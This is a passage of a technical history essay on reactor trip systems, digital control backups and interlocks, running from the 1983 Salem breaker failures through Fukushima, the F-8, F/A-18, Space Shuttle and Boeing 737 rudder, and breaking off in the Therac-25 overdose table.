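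On 26 February, after questions from NRC inspectors, the utility went back to the computer printout for the 22nd and found that the breakers had failed then as well. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes this as the first time a US commercial plant had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. "Anticipated transient without scram", usually shortened to ATWS, is the industry's term for a routine upset in which the rods fail to go in.

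Neither event did any damage, but the NRC analysis put the chance of each ending in core damage at 0.23%. That figure depends heavily on an assumed one-in-ten chance that the operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand. It may also be too high, because the model does not account for the low power at Salem. At full power the margin would have been much smaller. In material for the ACRS reviewers, NRC staff estimated that operators would have 40 to 100 seconds to act, depending on the design.

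### A worn latch and nine years of warnings

Both undervoltage attachments had stuck. A draft restart report filed with Houston's memorandum lists six possible contributors, including dirt, wear and poor lubrication, and concludes that they probably combined, with no single main cause. In ordinary industrial use, such an attachment might operate 20 or 30 times in its life. Salem's operated about 50 times a year and may have operated 400 or 500 times by 1983.

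Nobody had lubricated the attachments between their installation and January 1983, when maintenance staff sprayed them with a combined cleaner and lubricant while a Westinghouse technician supervised. Westinghouse's written advice was to apply a dry or nearly dry lubricant sparingly to two faces of the latch. The NRC's investigators thought the spray might have made matters worse by causing corrosion or removing what was left of the original lubricant.

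In December 1973, a trip breaker at the H. B. Robinson plant failed a routine test because of friction in the same linkage. Westinghouse issued maintenance recommendations early in 1974, but Salem's owner said in 1983 that it had not known they existed. In the meantime, single breakers had failed at several other plants. At Salem Unit 2, one failed during a test in August 1982 and another during a real trip on 6 January 1983. Because the second breaker in each pair could still trip the reactor, these failures looked like a repair problem rather than a warning that both could fail.

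The paperwork for the January repair classed it as unrelated to safety. The plant's master equipment list did not include the trip breakers, and the staff who prepared the work order did not ask the engineering department about them, although the plant's procedure required them to. Quality assurance staff therefore never reviewed the job.

Seven of the 28 plants that used this type of breaker had not been following Westinghouse's advice, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983). Their breakers passed the tests that the NRC ordered after Salem, but in tests at Maine Yankee and Calvert Cliffs, some General Electric breakers took several seconds to open. The slowest took about 25 seconds, whereas a healthy breaker should open in less than a tenth of a second.

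### How often to test

The utility proposed to test each undervoltage attachment every 31 days instead of every 62, and each shunt coil every 7 days. Until then, the rules had required a shunt coil test only in the week before a startup. To see whether these intervals were reasonable, Houston worked backwards from the target that the breakers should fail on no more than 3 in 100,000 occasions.

Suppose that faults begin at a rate of λ a year and stay hidden until the next test, t years after the last one. On average a fault has existed for half the interval, so the chance of finding the equipment broken at any given moment is about

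U = λt / 2

Houston first treated the two breakers as a single system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years. With λ = 1/250 and U = 0.00003, t is 0.015 years, or about 6 days.

He then treated them as independent. At a time s after the last test, the chance that both have failed is (λs)², and averaging this over the interval gives

U = λ²t² / 3

The records showed 21 single-breaker failures in 220 reactor-years, so λ is about 0.095 and t is roughly 35 days. The assumption about shared failure therefore changes the answer nearly sixfold, and Salem's breakers had just failed together twice in four days. Houston warned that both models might be "grossly oversimplified" and used them only to show that the utility's proposal was in a sensible range.

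He supported monthly tests of the undervoltage attachment but doubted that weekly tests of the shunt coil would help. While a breaker is out for testing, a bypass breaker takes its place and a single logic train controls both breakers in service, so one fault in that train could prevent an automatic trip. Staff might also forget to put everything back afterwards. Houston suggested testing the shunt coil every 30 days too.

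The weekly shunt-coil tests that Salem had been running since August 1982 gave another reason for caution. Each test jolted the breaker open while the undervoltage latch was still energised, and the investigators suspected that the jolts had nicked the latch's surfaces. If they were right, testing the working shunt coils had helped to wear out the undervoltage device that failed.

### A second device against poor maintenance

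In July 1983 the NRC required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants to connect the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil as well. The NRC's *Issue 75* lists this among other requirements. Plants had to test the two trip devices separately, because a breaker could open when both were triggered even if one had failed. They also had to review every unplanned shutdown before restarting and keep manufacturers' advice up to date for the life of the plant.

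An NRC task force wanted to go further and give Westinghouse reactors a separate shutdown system. W. Kerr, who chaired the ACRS meeting in May, pointed out that the task force itself had blamed the failure at Salem on poor maintenance and management. "How does this fix match the problem?" he asked. R. Mattson answered for the staff that different equipment would deal with one aspect of the failure, because breakers that relied on the undervoltage attachment alone tended to fail together. Other programmes would deal with maintenance and management.

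Mattson's answer is reasonable but incomplete. Staff who neglect one latch will probably neglect its twin, but the same neglect is less likely to disable a simpler device that works differently. At Salem, the shunt coils opened the breakers whose latches had stuck. But both devices act on the same breaker, so anything that jams the breaker defeats them both. A wholly separate shutdown system would avoid this, although the same maintenance department would still look after it. C. Mueller, a consultant at the meeting, thought the main problem was that the trip system was too sensitive to maintenance.

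In the end, the NRC's rule on ATWS required Westinghouse plants to install separate circuits, but not a second way of inserting the rods. The NRC's *Issue 115* explains that these circuits shut off the turbine and start the auxiliary feedwater pumps independently of the trip system. This keeps water in the steam generators so that they can continue removing heat if the rods stay up, but it does not stop the chain reaction.

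The reviewers also disagreed about what operators should do. The staff wanted them to trip the reactor by hand as soon as they saw a trip signal from the protection system, without checking whether the breakers had opened. E. Epler, another consultant, objected that a quick manual trip would conceal a failure of the automatic one, as had happened on 22 February. W. Kennedy replied for the staff that nobody should be troubleshooting with the reactor at power. The reviews that the NRC required after each shutdown were meant to catch such hidden failures, but they depend on somebody reading the printout.

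### Where the remaining risk lies

Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* examined about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995. It estimates that the automatic trip system would fail on 2.2 in 100,000 demands, with a range of about 0.6 to 5.7. If operators also trip the reactor by hand, the estimate falls to 0.55 in 100,000. Common-cause failures account for about 95% of the first figure. The leading ones are:

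| Shared failure | Share of risk, automatic trip only | Share of risk, with manual trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cards that feed the undervoltage coils | 46.1% | Bypassed by the manual switch |
| Bistables | 11.5% | 27.9% |
| Logic cards | 9.7% | Not among the leading causes |
| Signal processing modules | 7.8% | 18.9% |
| Trip breakers | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Control rods | 5.5% | 21.7% |

Better maintenance and the automatic shunt trip had made the breakers a minor part of the risk. The largest part now came from the single card in each train that supplies voltage to the undervoltage coil. If the card keeps supplying voltage when it should cut it off, the undervoltage coil does not trip the breaker. The shunt coil can trip a breaker whose undervoltage latch is stuck, but it does not help when the card fails this way, because its relay takes its signal from the same card.

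The manual switch bypasses the cards but still works through the breakers. Multiplying the shares by the totals shows that shared failure of the breakers contributes about 1.6 in a million in both columns, so an operator's action makes no difference to it.

Maintenance could also disable the cards. In 1989, work at one plant damaged both while the reactor was shut down, but staff found the fault before returning the reactor to power. The manufacturer's design and the maintenance procedures have since changed, although the laboratory still expected the cards to be the main source of risk.

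Those estimates rest on data more than 30 years old. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives more recent figures for circuit breakers in general. It reports 102 failures to open or close in 119,027 demands at US nuclear plants between 2006 and 2020, and an average of about 1.6 failures per thousand demands after allowing for differences between plants. This rate is for individual power-distribution breakers, so it cannot replace the estimate for a whole trip system, but it shows that a breaker used as the final element can still fail.

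### When every channel runs the same program

Computers have replaced much of the analogue electronics in newer and refurbished plants. A program does not wear out as a latch does, but any mistake in it is present in every copy from the start. If four channels run the same program and receive the same unusual combination of inputs, all four may go wrong at the same moment, and voting cannot detect the fault because the channels give the same wrong output.

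The usual safeguard against software failure is a diverse backup that can trip the reactor and start the most important cooling systems without using the same software. Some of these backups are hardwired, meaning that they use fixed circuits and run no program. Sizewell B, which began operating in England in 1995, has a computerised primary protection system and a secondary one that uses magnetic logic elements.

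The EPR, a later French and German design, relied more heavily on computers, using them for both its protection system and its ordinary plant controls. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that these two systems were not independent enough. For the British version, the designers added a Non-Computerised Safety System, built from hardwired electronics, to bring the reactor to a safe state if the computerised systems fail. Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, will have this backup.

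A hardwired backup does not share software with the main shutdown system, but the two may still share sensors, batteries or technicians. The backup also adds equipment that can fail or shut the reactor down needlessly, and the plant has to maintain it for decades.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved towards letting applicants argue that they do not need a diverse automatic backup. It set its policy on shared failures of digital systems in 1993. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to accept risk-based arguments, including arguments for having no such backup. According to the NRC, the commissioners agreed, with edits, on 25 May 2023.

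The policy that the NRC adopted requires an applicant to provide a diverse backup if a shared failure would contribute significantly to risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures deal with it adequately. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable, though an applicant may propose another approach if the plant is as safe without them. The NRC's *Final Revision to Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) updated the guidance its reviewers use to judge such cases.

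How well this works depends on whether anyone can estimate the risk of a shared software fault. The latest evidence is the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, June 2026), which identifies 636 possible failures of digital equipment at US plants between 1997 and 2023. Hardware played a part in 76.9% of them and software in 28.0%, with 31 events counted under both. The annual count fell from a peak of 57 in 2001 to two in 2023.

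These numbers are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about protection systems. More than half of the failures were in radiation monitors and the computers that display plant data, and the records gave no known cause for 61% of the software failures. A fault that would disable every channel at once could matter a great deal even if it never appeared in 26 years of such records.

### Ranking commands at the final element

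Once a plant has a backup, two systems can send different commands to the same valve, so something has to decide which command takes priority. For example, a valve may need to open to cool the reactor when the protection system has failed and sends no command. The hardwired backup commands the valve to open, but the ordinary control computer still commands it to close.

In many newer designs, each valve or pump has a priority module between it and all the systems that can command it. The module ranks the commands and passes on the highest. Designers usually build the deciding part from simple fixed logic, because testers can then check its response to every combination of inputs. For a valve whose safe position is open, the rule can be as short as this:

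open = P or B or N

close = C and not (P or B or N)

Here P and B are commands to open from the protection system and the hardwired backup, while N and C are commands to open and close from the ordinary controls. The results include:

| Protection system | Hardwired backup | Ordinary controls | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | No command | Close | Closes |
| Open | No command | Close | Opens |
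| No command | Open | Close | Opens |
| Open | Open | Close | Opens |

A lever frame locks the levers to prevent conflicting movements, whereas a priority module receives commands from every system and selects between conflicting ones just before they reach the machinery. A program error in the ordinary controls therefore cannot keep a valve shut when a safety system commands it to open.

A higher-ranked system that can command movement in both directions can block the systems below it. For example, if the protection computer ranks above the backup and can also command the valve to close, a faulty program could send "close" indefinitely and the backup could never open the valve. The rule above avoids this by giving P and B only one command each, in the safe direction. If the computer fails and sends nothing, the backup still works. If it sends "open" by mistake, the valve moves to the position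 its designers chose as safe.

Every system above the module shares it. A plant may use hundreds of the same type, and a design fault in that type would affect the backup as well as the computer. The rule also requires someone to decide, years before any accident, which position is safe.

### Fukushima Unit 1 and the wrong safe position

That decision is easy for control rods, because they belong in the core in almost any emergency. It is harder for cooling, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat even after the rods drop, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown. A valve that must be open to remove this heat may have to be closed in another kind of accident.

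Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had an isolation condenser to remove this heat. Steam rose from the reactor through pipes into a tank of water, condensed there and flowed back under gravity, so the system needed no pumps. Each of its two loops had four motor-driven valves. Two were inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and ran on alternating current. The other two were outside it and ran on batteries. Operators normally left three valves open in each loop and started or stopped the flow with the fourth.

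The pipes carried steam from the reactor out of the containment, so a break in one could have released radioactive steam. A detection circuit closed the valves if it sensed the high flow that a broken pipe would cause. The circuit was de-energised to trip, so a loss of control power produced the same signal as a broken pipe.

An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and the control rods were inserted. The condenser started automatically six minutes later. It cooled the reactor faster than the operating limit of 55°C an hour, so the operators stopped it and then ran one loop intermittently by opening and closing its fourth valve. That valve happened to be closed when the tsunami flooded the plant at about 15:37 and disabled the alternating current and the batteries.

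As the control power failed, the detection circuit signalled the valves to close, although no pipe had broken. Some battery power returned at about 18:18, and the panel showed that an outer valve was closed when it should have been open. The operators opened both outer valves in that loop and saw steam from the condenser, but the steam soon stopped. Fearing that the tank was running dry, they closed one of the valves again at 18:25. They reopened it at about 21:30, when the core was probably already melting. For much of the evening, managers in the site's emergency centre believed that the condenser was working. When workers checked the tank that October, it was still about two-thirds full.

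The cooling stopped partly because of the automatic signal and partly because the operators had already closed one valve, which they could not have opened from the control room after the flood without battery power. The signal also made recovery much harder because it commanded valves to close that nobody had intended to close, including the pair inside the containment, where no one could reach them or see how far they had moved.

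Closing was the right response to a broken pipe, but in a blackout it cut off one of the few cooling systems that could have run without pumps. The designers had treated loss of control power as a sign of a leak, though that day a flood had caused it.

The design did not guarantee that the valves would close. A motor-driven valve stays where it is when its motor loses power, so the inner valves could close only if the detection circuit lost power while alternating current was still available. They would stay open if the alternating current failed first, and stop partway if it failed while they were moving. At Unit 1 both supplies failed within minutes of each other, so the positions of those valves depended on which electrical panels the water reached first.

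## Backup flight controls behind computers, 1970s to 2000

An aircraft in flight, unlike a reactor, has no safe stopped state, so its fallback must take over in whatever attitude the failed controller left the aircraft and keep steering it.

In older aircraft, rods and cables ran from the pilot's stick to hydraulic actuators, which moved the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A fly-by-wire aircraft uses electrical signals instead, and in a digital one those signals pass through a computer. A program error can therefore stop the pilot's commands from reaching the control surfaces. NASA studied this problem on a converted Navy fighter, the F-8C. In 1972 it became the first digital fly-by-wire aircraft to operate without a mechanical backup, according to Tomayko's *Computers Take Flight*. NASA gave it two generations of electronic backup instead.

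### A valve that shut out the computer

The first version had a single digital computer left over from the Apollo programme. Its backup was three analogue channels, circuits that turned the stick's position into commands without software. The computer and the analogue channels shared a set of secondary actuators, small hydraulic rams that worked the valves of the larger actuators on the control surfaces.

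In *Mechanization of and Experience with a Triplex Fly-by-Wire Backup Control System*, Lock, Petersen and Whitman describe how control of a secondary actuator was transferred. The computer commanded two valves, an active valve that moved the ram and a second that served as a check. A spring-centred sliding spool sat between the two valves' output pressures.

1. If the two pressures differed by more than a set amount, the spool slid to one side.
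2. This released the pressure supplying the computer's valves into the return line.
3. Without that pressure, another valve shifted and blocked the computer's active valve from the ram.
4. A pressure switch opened, and a logic circuit energised three solenoids that connected the backup channels.

The hydraulics removed the computer from control before the backup took over, regardless of what the program was commanding. Only the last step of the handover needed electricity, and the backup channels had batteries that could power them for at least an hour.

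The pressure switch could also start a handover when nothing was wrong with the computer. It disengaged the computer if the supply pressure fell to 600 psi, and the pilot could not re-engage it below 800 psi. On two landings, the pressure dropped far enough to put the F-8 on its backup because the engine was idling and the controls were moving a great deal as the aircraft rolled along the runway, but the pilots noticed no jolt when the backup took over.

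### Three computers and an analogue bypass

For the second version, NASA installed three digital computers and a new analogue backup, the computer bypass system, which its manufacturer described in Sperry Flight Systems' *Description and Theory of Operation of the Computer By-Pass System* (1978). Solid-state switches and fixed logic circuits replaced the sliding spool and switched control between the computers and the bypass, still without depending on a flight program.

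Each of the three computers sends its command for a control surface to its own channel, and the channels exchange commands and select the middle value. If they receive 2, 3 and 4 volts, all three drive the actuator with 3 volts. If the channel at 4 volts then fails and jumps to 8, the middle value is still 3, so the surface does not move.

A comparator circuit checks how far each channel is from the middle value. In pitch, which the elevators on the tail control, the comparator trips if the difference exceeds 2.84 volts for 0.2 seconds. One volt corresponds to about 2.4 degrees of elevator, so the limit is 6.82 degrees in either direction. The limits are 5.96 degrees for the rudder and 10.94 degrees for the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft.

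A window of 6.82 degrees is more than a fifth of the elevator's full range of about 30 degrees. This width does little harm when one channel deviates, because the surface follows the middle command. A channel stuck at zero is harder to detect, because it stays inside the window as long as the other two command less than 6.82 degrees. A second failure could then occur before anyone notices the first.

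The middle of three commands is trustworthy only if at least two of them are good. Sperry calls this the two-out-of-three-valid principle, and most of the switching logic follows from it. In pitch, for example:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| One channel strays outside the window | That channel switches to its analogue input, and a warning light comes on |
| Two channels stray for one elevator only | That elevator moves to a fixed position, 5 degrees leading edge down |
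| Two channels stray for both elevators | Pitch control passes to the bypass |
| Two computers report that they have failed | All three axes pass to the bypass |

In the second row, the logic does not use the bypass even though it is available. This is probably because each computer sends one pitch command, which the electronics split between the left and right elevators, so a computer error would affect both sides. If only one side disagrees, the fault is likely to be in circuits that the bypass also uses, and changing controllers would not help.

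The three channels also had to change over together. Suppose the comparators in channels A and B have tripped on the rudder, so all three channels should move to the bypass. Channel A might finish first because of small timing differences and reset its comparator. Channels B and C would then detect only one tripped comparator instead of two and stay on the computers while A was on the bypass. Sperry's engineers added a 15-millisecond delay before the reset so that every channel could finish changing over.

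One combination of faults could leave the bypass flying the aircraft while the panel still showed the computers in control. If one channel's comparators tripped on both sides and the computer in a different channel failed, two of the three inputs on each side were analogue, so the middle one would usually be an analogue command. Sperry considered this harmless because the remaining computer would trip its comparators as soon as it disagreed with the bypass, and the formal handover would follow.

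### Copying the primary's command

If the bypass had simply waited with its own idea of where the elevator should be, the elevator would have jumped at the moment of handover. To prevent this, the bypass continuously matches its output to the computers' command. Its command b is the sum of the stick signal s and a stored correction c:

b = s + c

While the computers fly the aircraft, a circuit keeps adjusting c so that b equals their middle command d. The correction is therefore

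c = d − s

and at the moment of handover the bypass is already commanding d. In pitch the circuit can follow changes of up to about 37 degrees of elevator a second.

The stored correction stays at its last value after the handover, which can be a nuisance. Suppose the stick position corresponds to 2 degrees of elevator while the computers are commanding 5, perhaps to steady the aircraft in a gust, so the correction is 3 degrees. If the bypass takes over at that moment and the pilot centres the stick, the elevator settles at 3 degrees instead of zero, and the pilot has to trim out the difference by hand.

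An 8-bit counter holds the correction and also stores the pilot's trim setting. Its 256 values have to span the elevator's whole range to match any command the computers might give, so each step moves the elevator by about 0.2 degrees, and the pilot can feel the steps when trimming. A larger counter would have solved this, but there was no room for one in the box. A narrower range would have allowed finer trim but would have caused a worse jolt at some handovers.

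The first version of the F-8 used the same method. Its pilots switched to the backup about 40 times, at least once per flight, and Lock and colleagues report that the control surfaces moved less than 1 degree each time. These were easy handovers, made in level flight so that the crew could realign a navigation unit. In the simulator, a handover during an abrupt stick movement could leave the aircraft badly out of trim.

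An unused backup can fail unnoticed, as the trip breakers at Salem had. The F-8's electronics therefore compared the three bypass channels while the computers were flying the aircraft, and turned on a light if the channels disagreed. Before each flight, an automatic sequence of 112 tests checked the electronics and actuators. An interlock on the landing gear prevented anyone from starting the sequence in the air.

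### Control moves only towards the backup

The F-8's automatic logic could transfer an axis from the computers to the bypass, but only the pilot could transfer it back, by pressing a button for that axis. The electronics accepted the request only if at least two computers were working and at least two channels agreed. To put all three axes on the bypass at once, the pilot only had to use a paddle switch on the stick.

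The one-way rule matters most when a fault is intermittent. A computer that has just failed may look healthy again a second later, especially once it is no longer controlling anything. If the logic handed control back whenever the computer looked healthy, the two controllers could alternate, and repeated switching can destabilise an aircraft even if each controller is stable alone. The rule allows at most one automatic handover per axis until the pilot intervenes. However, a false alarm leaves the aircraft on simpler controls until the pilot has time to deal with it.

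### Three pistons on one ram

Voting on the commands could not by itself stop a faulty valve from moving the surface, so each of the F-8's secondary actuators had one ram driven by three pistons, each with its own valve, electronics and hydraulic supply. The sum of their forces moved the ram. When a monitor detected a faulty channel, it cut the current to a solenoid, which let hydraulic fluid flow freely past that channel's piston. The other two pistons could then move the ram without having to push against it.

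Adding the pistons' forces together also made healthy channels oppose each other. The valves were so sensitive that an imbalance of 0.3 milliamps between channels could make one piston push with its full force against the others, so a monitor that checked for opposing pistons would have detected them constantly. Sperry Flight Systems added a feedback signal that moved each piston's pressure towards the middle of the three. The signal was too weak and slow to hide a real fault. If a piston's pressure still differed from the middle value by more than 1,200 psi for 0.4 seconds, the electronics disengaged that piston.

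After a second failure, two channels disagree and there is no majority to show which is right, so both have to go. The original design allowed up to 50 milliseconds between the two disengagements. Suppose the healthy channel let go first and the faulty one was driving an aileron at full speed, 15 inches of ram travel a second. As 2 inches of travel moves the aileron 60 degrees, it would move

0.05 × 15 × (60 / 2) = 22.5 degrees

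before the faulty channel let go as well. Sperry tightened the limit to 5 milliseconds, which reduces the movement to about 2 degrees.

When all three channels are off, springs push the ram to a preset position. The rudder is centered, the elevators are 2.5 degrees leading edge down, and the ailerons are 10 degrees trailing edge down. Sperry warned pilots not to reset or manually re-engage an actuator after two failures, because the faulty channel might drive the control surface to its limit.

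The secondary actuators drew on three hydraulic systems, but the power actuators that moved the surfaces drew on only two of them. Losing those two would have disabled every main control surface, whichever controller was in control of the aircraft.

### More than 80 missions

Jarvis and Szalai's *Ground and Flight Test Experience with a Triply Redundant Digital Fly-by-Wire Control* covers more than 80 missions with the three-computer version. One computer failed on each of four flights, and each time the aircraft continued on the other two. Control never had to transfer automatically to the bypass.

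NASA had fitted the bypass mainly to protect against a software fault shared by all three computers. The flights did not test it against such a fault, but one was plausible, because engineers were still finding software errors after almost a year of verification and 1,750 hours of running time. None of the errors ended a flight, though Jarvis and Szalai say that one could have if events had occurred in a certain order.

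NASA later tried running backup software on the primary computers. *Flight test of a resident backup software system* reports that control passed from one program to the other with essentially no jolt. According to NASA, many experimental and production aircraft have since used the method. It saves the weight and expense of separate electronics, and the backup can take over after an error in the primary program, but not if the processors stop.

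### The F/A-18's return to a linkage

The Navy's F/A-18 had the first production digital fly-by-wire system, and its designers kept a mechanical backup. *F/A-18 Flight Control System* (Harschburger, 2002), a set of lecture slides by a retired Boeing engineer, lists the Navy's reasons for caution: wiring, connectors and generators had a poor record in the fleet, ships' radio and radar could interfere with electronics, and a software fault might affect every computer.

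Four electronic channels controlled the surfaces, and the backup was a mechanical linkage from the stick to the stabilators, the movable horizontal tail surfaces. These could control both pitch and roll, so a pilot with only the linkage still had some control of each. Further slides from the same course, published by MIT (2002), show that each type of surface had its own safe state. After too many failures, an aileron's actuator acted as a damper to stop the surface fluttering, the flaps at the front of the wing locked in place, and those at the back retracted to neutral. The stabilator actuators kept working through two failures and then switched to the linkage.

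A mechanical backup can track the primary without any circuit. Murphy and Haskins (1982), in *A Parallel Fly-By-Wire Helicopter Control System*, built a laboratory system for Bell Helicopter in which a linkage physically connected a second pilot's control to the actuator. As the electronics moved the actuator, the linkage moved that control to match, so it was always in position for a handover. Valves switched the actuator to mechanical control if the second pilot pressed a switch, if all four electrical paths disengaged or if electrical power failed. They still recommended removing the mechanical backup once the electrical system had proved itself.

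F/A-18 crews found that the linkage could take over when they did not want it to. Girard (2000), in *F/A-18A testing of flight control system reversion to mechanical backup*, writes that reversions had "increased dramatically in recent years". The Canadian air force's test establishment at Cold Lake, Alberta, set out to identify the triggers and to find an engine speed above which an F/A-18 flying on one engine was unlikely to revert.

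The test crews had to force the aircraft into its emergency mode in flight. They flew on one engine and put a heavy load on the hydraulic system by moving the stick back and forth and operating equipment such as the flaps and landing gear. This caused reversions to the backup, so a shortage of hydraulic power could trigger them even when the flight computers were working. The engine drives the hydraulic pump, which delivers less fluid at lower engine speeds. More than twenty years earlier, the F-8 had switched to its backup on the runway in much the same way.

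The Canadian tests were meant to find a minimum engine speed for pilots to maintain. Such a rule would make an unwanted handover less likely without changing the mechanism, but it would work only if the pilot could keep the remaining engine above that speed, including on the approach to land.

### The Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle had no mechanical linkage, and its original design had no backup for its flight program. Four computers ran the same software, and a fifth handled less critical jobs. Chevers recounts in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a panel reviewing the plans for the first approach and landing tests recommended a backup because it thought the scheme for keeping the four computers in step was complex and disliked the lack of direct manual control.

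NASA worried that a programming error would affect all four computers at once. Humphrey and Price, in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, say that the software for the first orbital flight contained more than 400,000 computer words, and that testing every combination of its branches would have taken more than 10,000 years. NASA considered adding more checks within the primary software, but the software's designers thought they had already taken every practical measure. A complete second version would have cost too much. NASA therefore chose a smaller program, written by a separate contractor for the fifth computer, that could get the Shuttle to a safe orbit or back to the ground.

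Data could pass from the primary computers to the backup but never in the other direction, so a faulty backup could not corrupt the primary. The backup took as little data from the primary as possible. It compared the copies it received from the four primary computers, then checked that the result was reasonable. It also read the Shuttle's sensors by monitoring the same data lines as the primary.

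A crew member handed control from the primary system to the backup by pressing a button on the commander's or pilot's hand controller. A set of electronic modules then changed which computers could send commands to the engines and control surfaces. According to the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook (1994)*, a training manual for the Shuttle's computer system, these modules blocked the backup's commands from the critical data lines until someone pressed the button, then blocked the primary's commands and let the backup's through. The crew could also set a switch that prevented an individual computer from sending commands on those lines, regardless of its software.

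The handover might come halfway through a critical sequence, such as the commands that separate the boosters. If the backup detected that the primary had not completed a sequence properly, it restarted it from the beginning. It also read the current state of the equipment before sending commands, to avoid jerking or overloading the actuators.

Before the Shuttle, NASA used automatic handover on the Skylab space station, where software could switch control from the primary computer to a second one if it detected a problem, according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*. In 1971 the Draper Laboratory proposed automatic switching to a full backup for the Shuttle. Tomayko (1988), in *Computers in Spaceflight*, says that designers later dropped the idea because a software fault could trigger the switch too early. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* adds that the backup eventually adopted was not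 allowed to make the primary less reliable, and an automatic switch would have added a way for a healthy primary to lose control.

An automatic switch would also have had difficulty detecting the fault that the backup was there for. If all four primary computers made the same error, a circuit might detect only that the backup disagreed with the other four, which is not a good reason to switch to it. A crew can use other evidence, such as whether the Shuttle is on course. But people take time to decide, as the operators at Salem did, and a Shuttle losing control during launch might not have left the crew that much time.

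The backup grew larger and less separate from the primary system than planned. It had about 12,000 words of software for the landing tests and nearly 100,000 for orbital flight. To save money, its developers tested it with data from the primary system. In one test, the two systems agreed closely, but Chevers reports that both were wrong. The error would have mattered little in flight, but it showed that separate programmers could still share a mistake through their test data. The backup team did more independent checking afterwards.

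A few hours before the first orbital launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the primary. The cause was a timing error in the primary, which the backup had detected, although the backup at first appeared to be at fault. Chevers says the mission could have flown safely with the error.

NASA had expected to remove the backup after the test flights. Humphrey and Price explain that reported faults in the primary software rose and fell with the number of changes to it. When changes became less frequent, the reports tailed off gradually rather than stopping. NASA was planning many more changes, so it expected more hidden errors and kept the backup. At the time of Chevers's account, no crew had needed it, and NASA had cancelled a plan to test it in orbit.

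### The Boeing 737 rudder valve

A mechanical backup cannot have a programming error, but its parts can still fail together. The Boeing 737 had one rudder panel and one main hydraulic actuator, while other large twin-engine airliners had a divided rudder or several actuators. Two hydraulic systems supplied the 737's actuator, but the fluid from both was directed by a single valve, which contained much of the rudder's redundancy.

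The valve had two tubular slides, one inside the other. Pressing a rudder pedal moved the inner (primary) slide first. If the rudder had to move faster, the outer (secondary) slide moved too and let more fluid through. If either slide jammed, the other was supposed to counteract it, but the two shared one housing, one fluid and one input linkage.

On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427 flew into the wake of an airliner ahead while approaching Pittsburgh. It rolled left and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. Investigators linked the crash to that of another 737 at Colorado Springs in 1991, which had killed 25, and later to a 1996 incident near Richmond, Virginia, in which the crew regained control and landed.

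In 1996 investigators chilled the actuator recovered from Flight 427 and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it. The secondary slide jammed against the housing. The temperature difference was more extreme than they expected in normal flight, but the result led Boeing to test what happened when the secondary slide stuck. A hard push on the pedal could flex the linkage and drive the primary slide beyond its normal travel, where it lined up with the wrong passages. Fluid then went to the wrong side of the piston, and the rudder moved the opposite way to the pedal.

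Flight tests by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) showed that below about 187 knots, with the flaps set as they were on Flight 427, the controls on the wings could not overcome a fully deflected rudder. The aircraft was flying at about 190 knots, and pulling back on the control column to stay level would have raised that threshold, so the crew might not have been able to recover.

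The NTSB concluded in 1999 that the rudder had most likely reversed because the secondary slide jammed and the primary slide travelled too far. It based this conclusion on the tests, on simulations that matched the recorded flight path and on the similar behaviour of the other two aircraft. It could not prove the conclusion because the flight recorder had not recorded the positions of the rudder or the pedals, and the valve showed no clear sign of a jam, though the NTSB found that a jam could occur without leaving one. Boeing argued that the evidence was insufficient and that a pilot might have pressed the left pedal and held it down.

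The rudder reversal did not involve software, unlike the later 737 MAX accidents, in which a cutout switch could disconnect the motor that the software was driving. Boeing redesigned the 737's rudder valve to prevent this kind of reversal, but the NTSB was concerned that other jams remained possible while one valve and one actuator controlled the whole rudder. It called for a reliably redundant way of moving the rudder, and in 2002 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to fit 737s with a new rudder control system.

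## Interlocks replaced, bypassed or defeated, 1982 to 2026

The F-8 and the Space Shuttle carried a separate backup because NASA did not fully trust their programs. Other manufacturers have removed physical safeguards when they added a computer, or have let the computer bypass them. The best-known example of removal is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

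### What the removed hardware had done

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with a narrow electron beam, using magnets to sweep the beam and spread it out. To reach deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target that turned them into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment.

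A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. In its third position, the field-light position, a mirror and a lamp showed staff where the beam would land. The beam was not supposed to fire with the turntable in this position. The danger was that the machine might produce the X-ray current without the target and filter in place. Leveson says in *Medical Devices* that manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this.

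AECL's previous machine, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. It could work without its computer, which was added for convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all the older safety hardware. Three microswitches still sensed the turntable's position, but their signals went to the software, which controlled whether the beam could fire.

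### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed dose in use at the time). The doses below are estimates, because the machine's instruments could not measure a beam this intense.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
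| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
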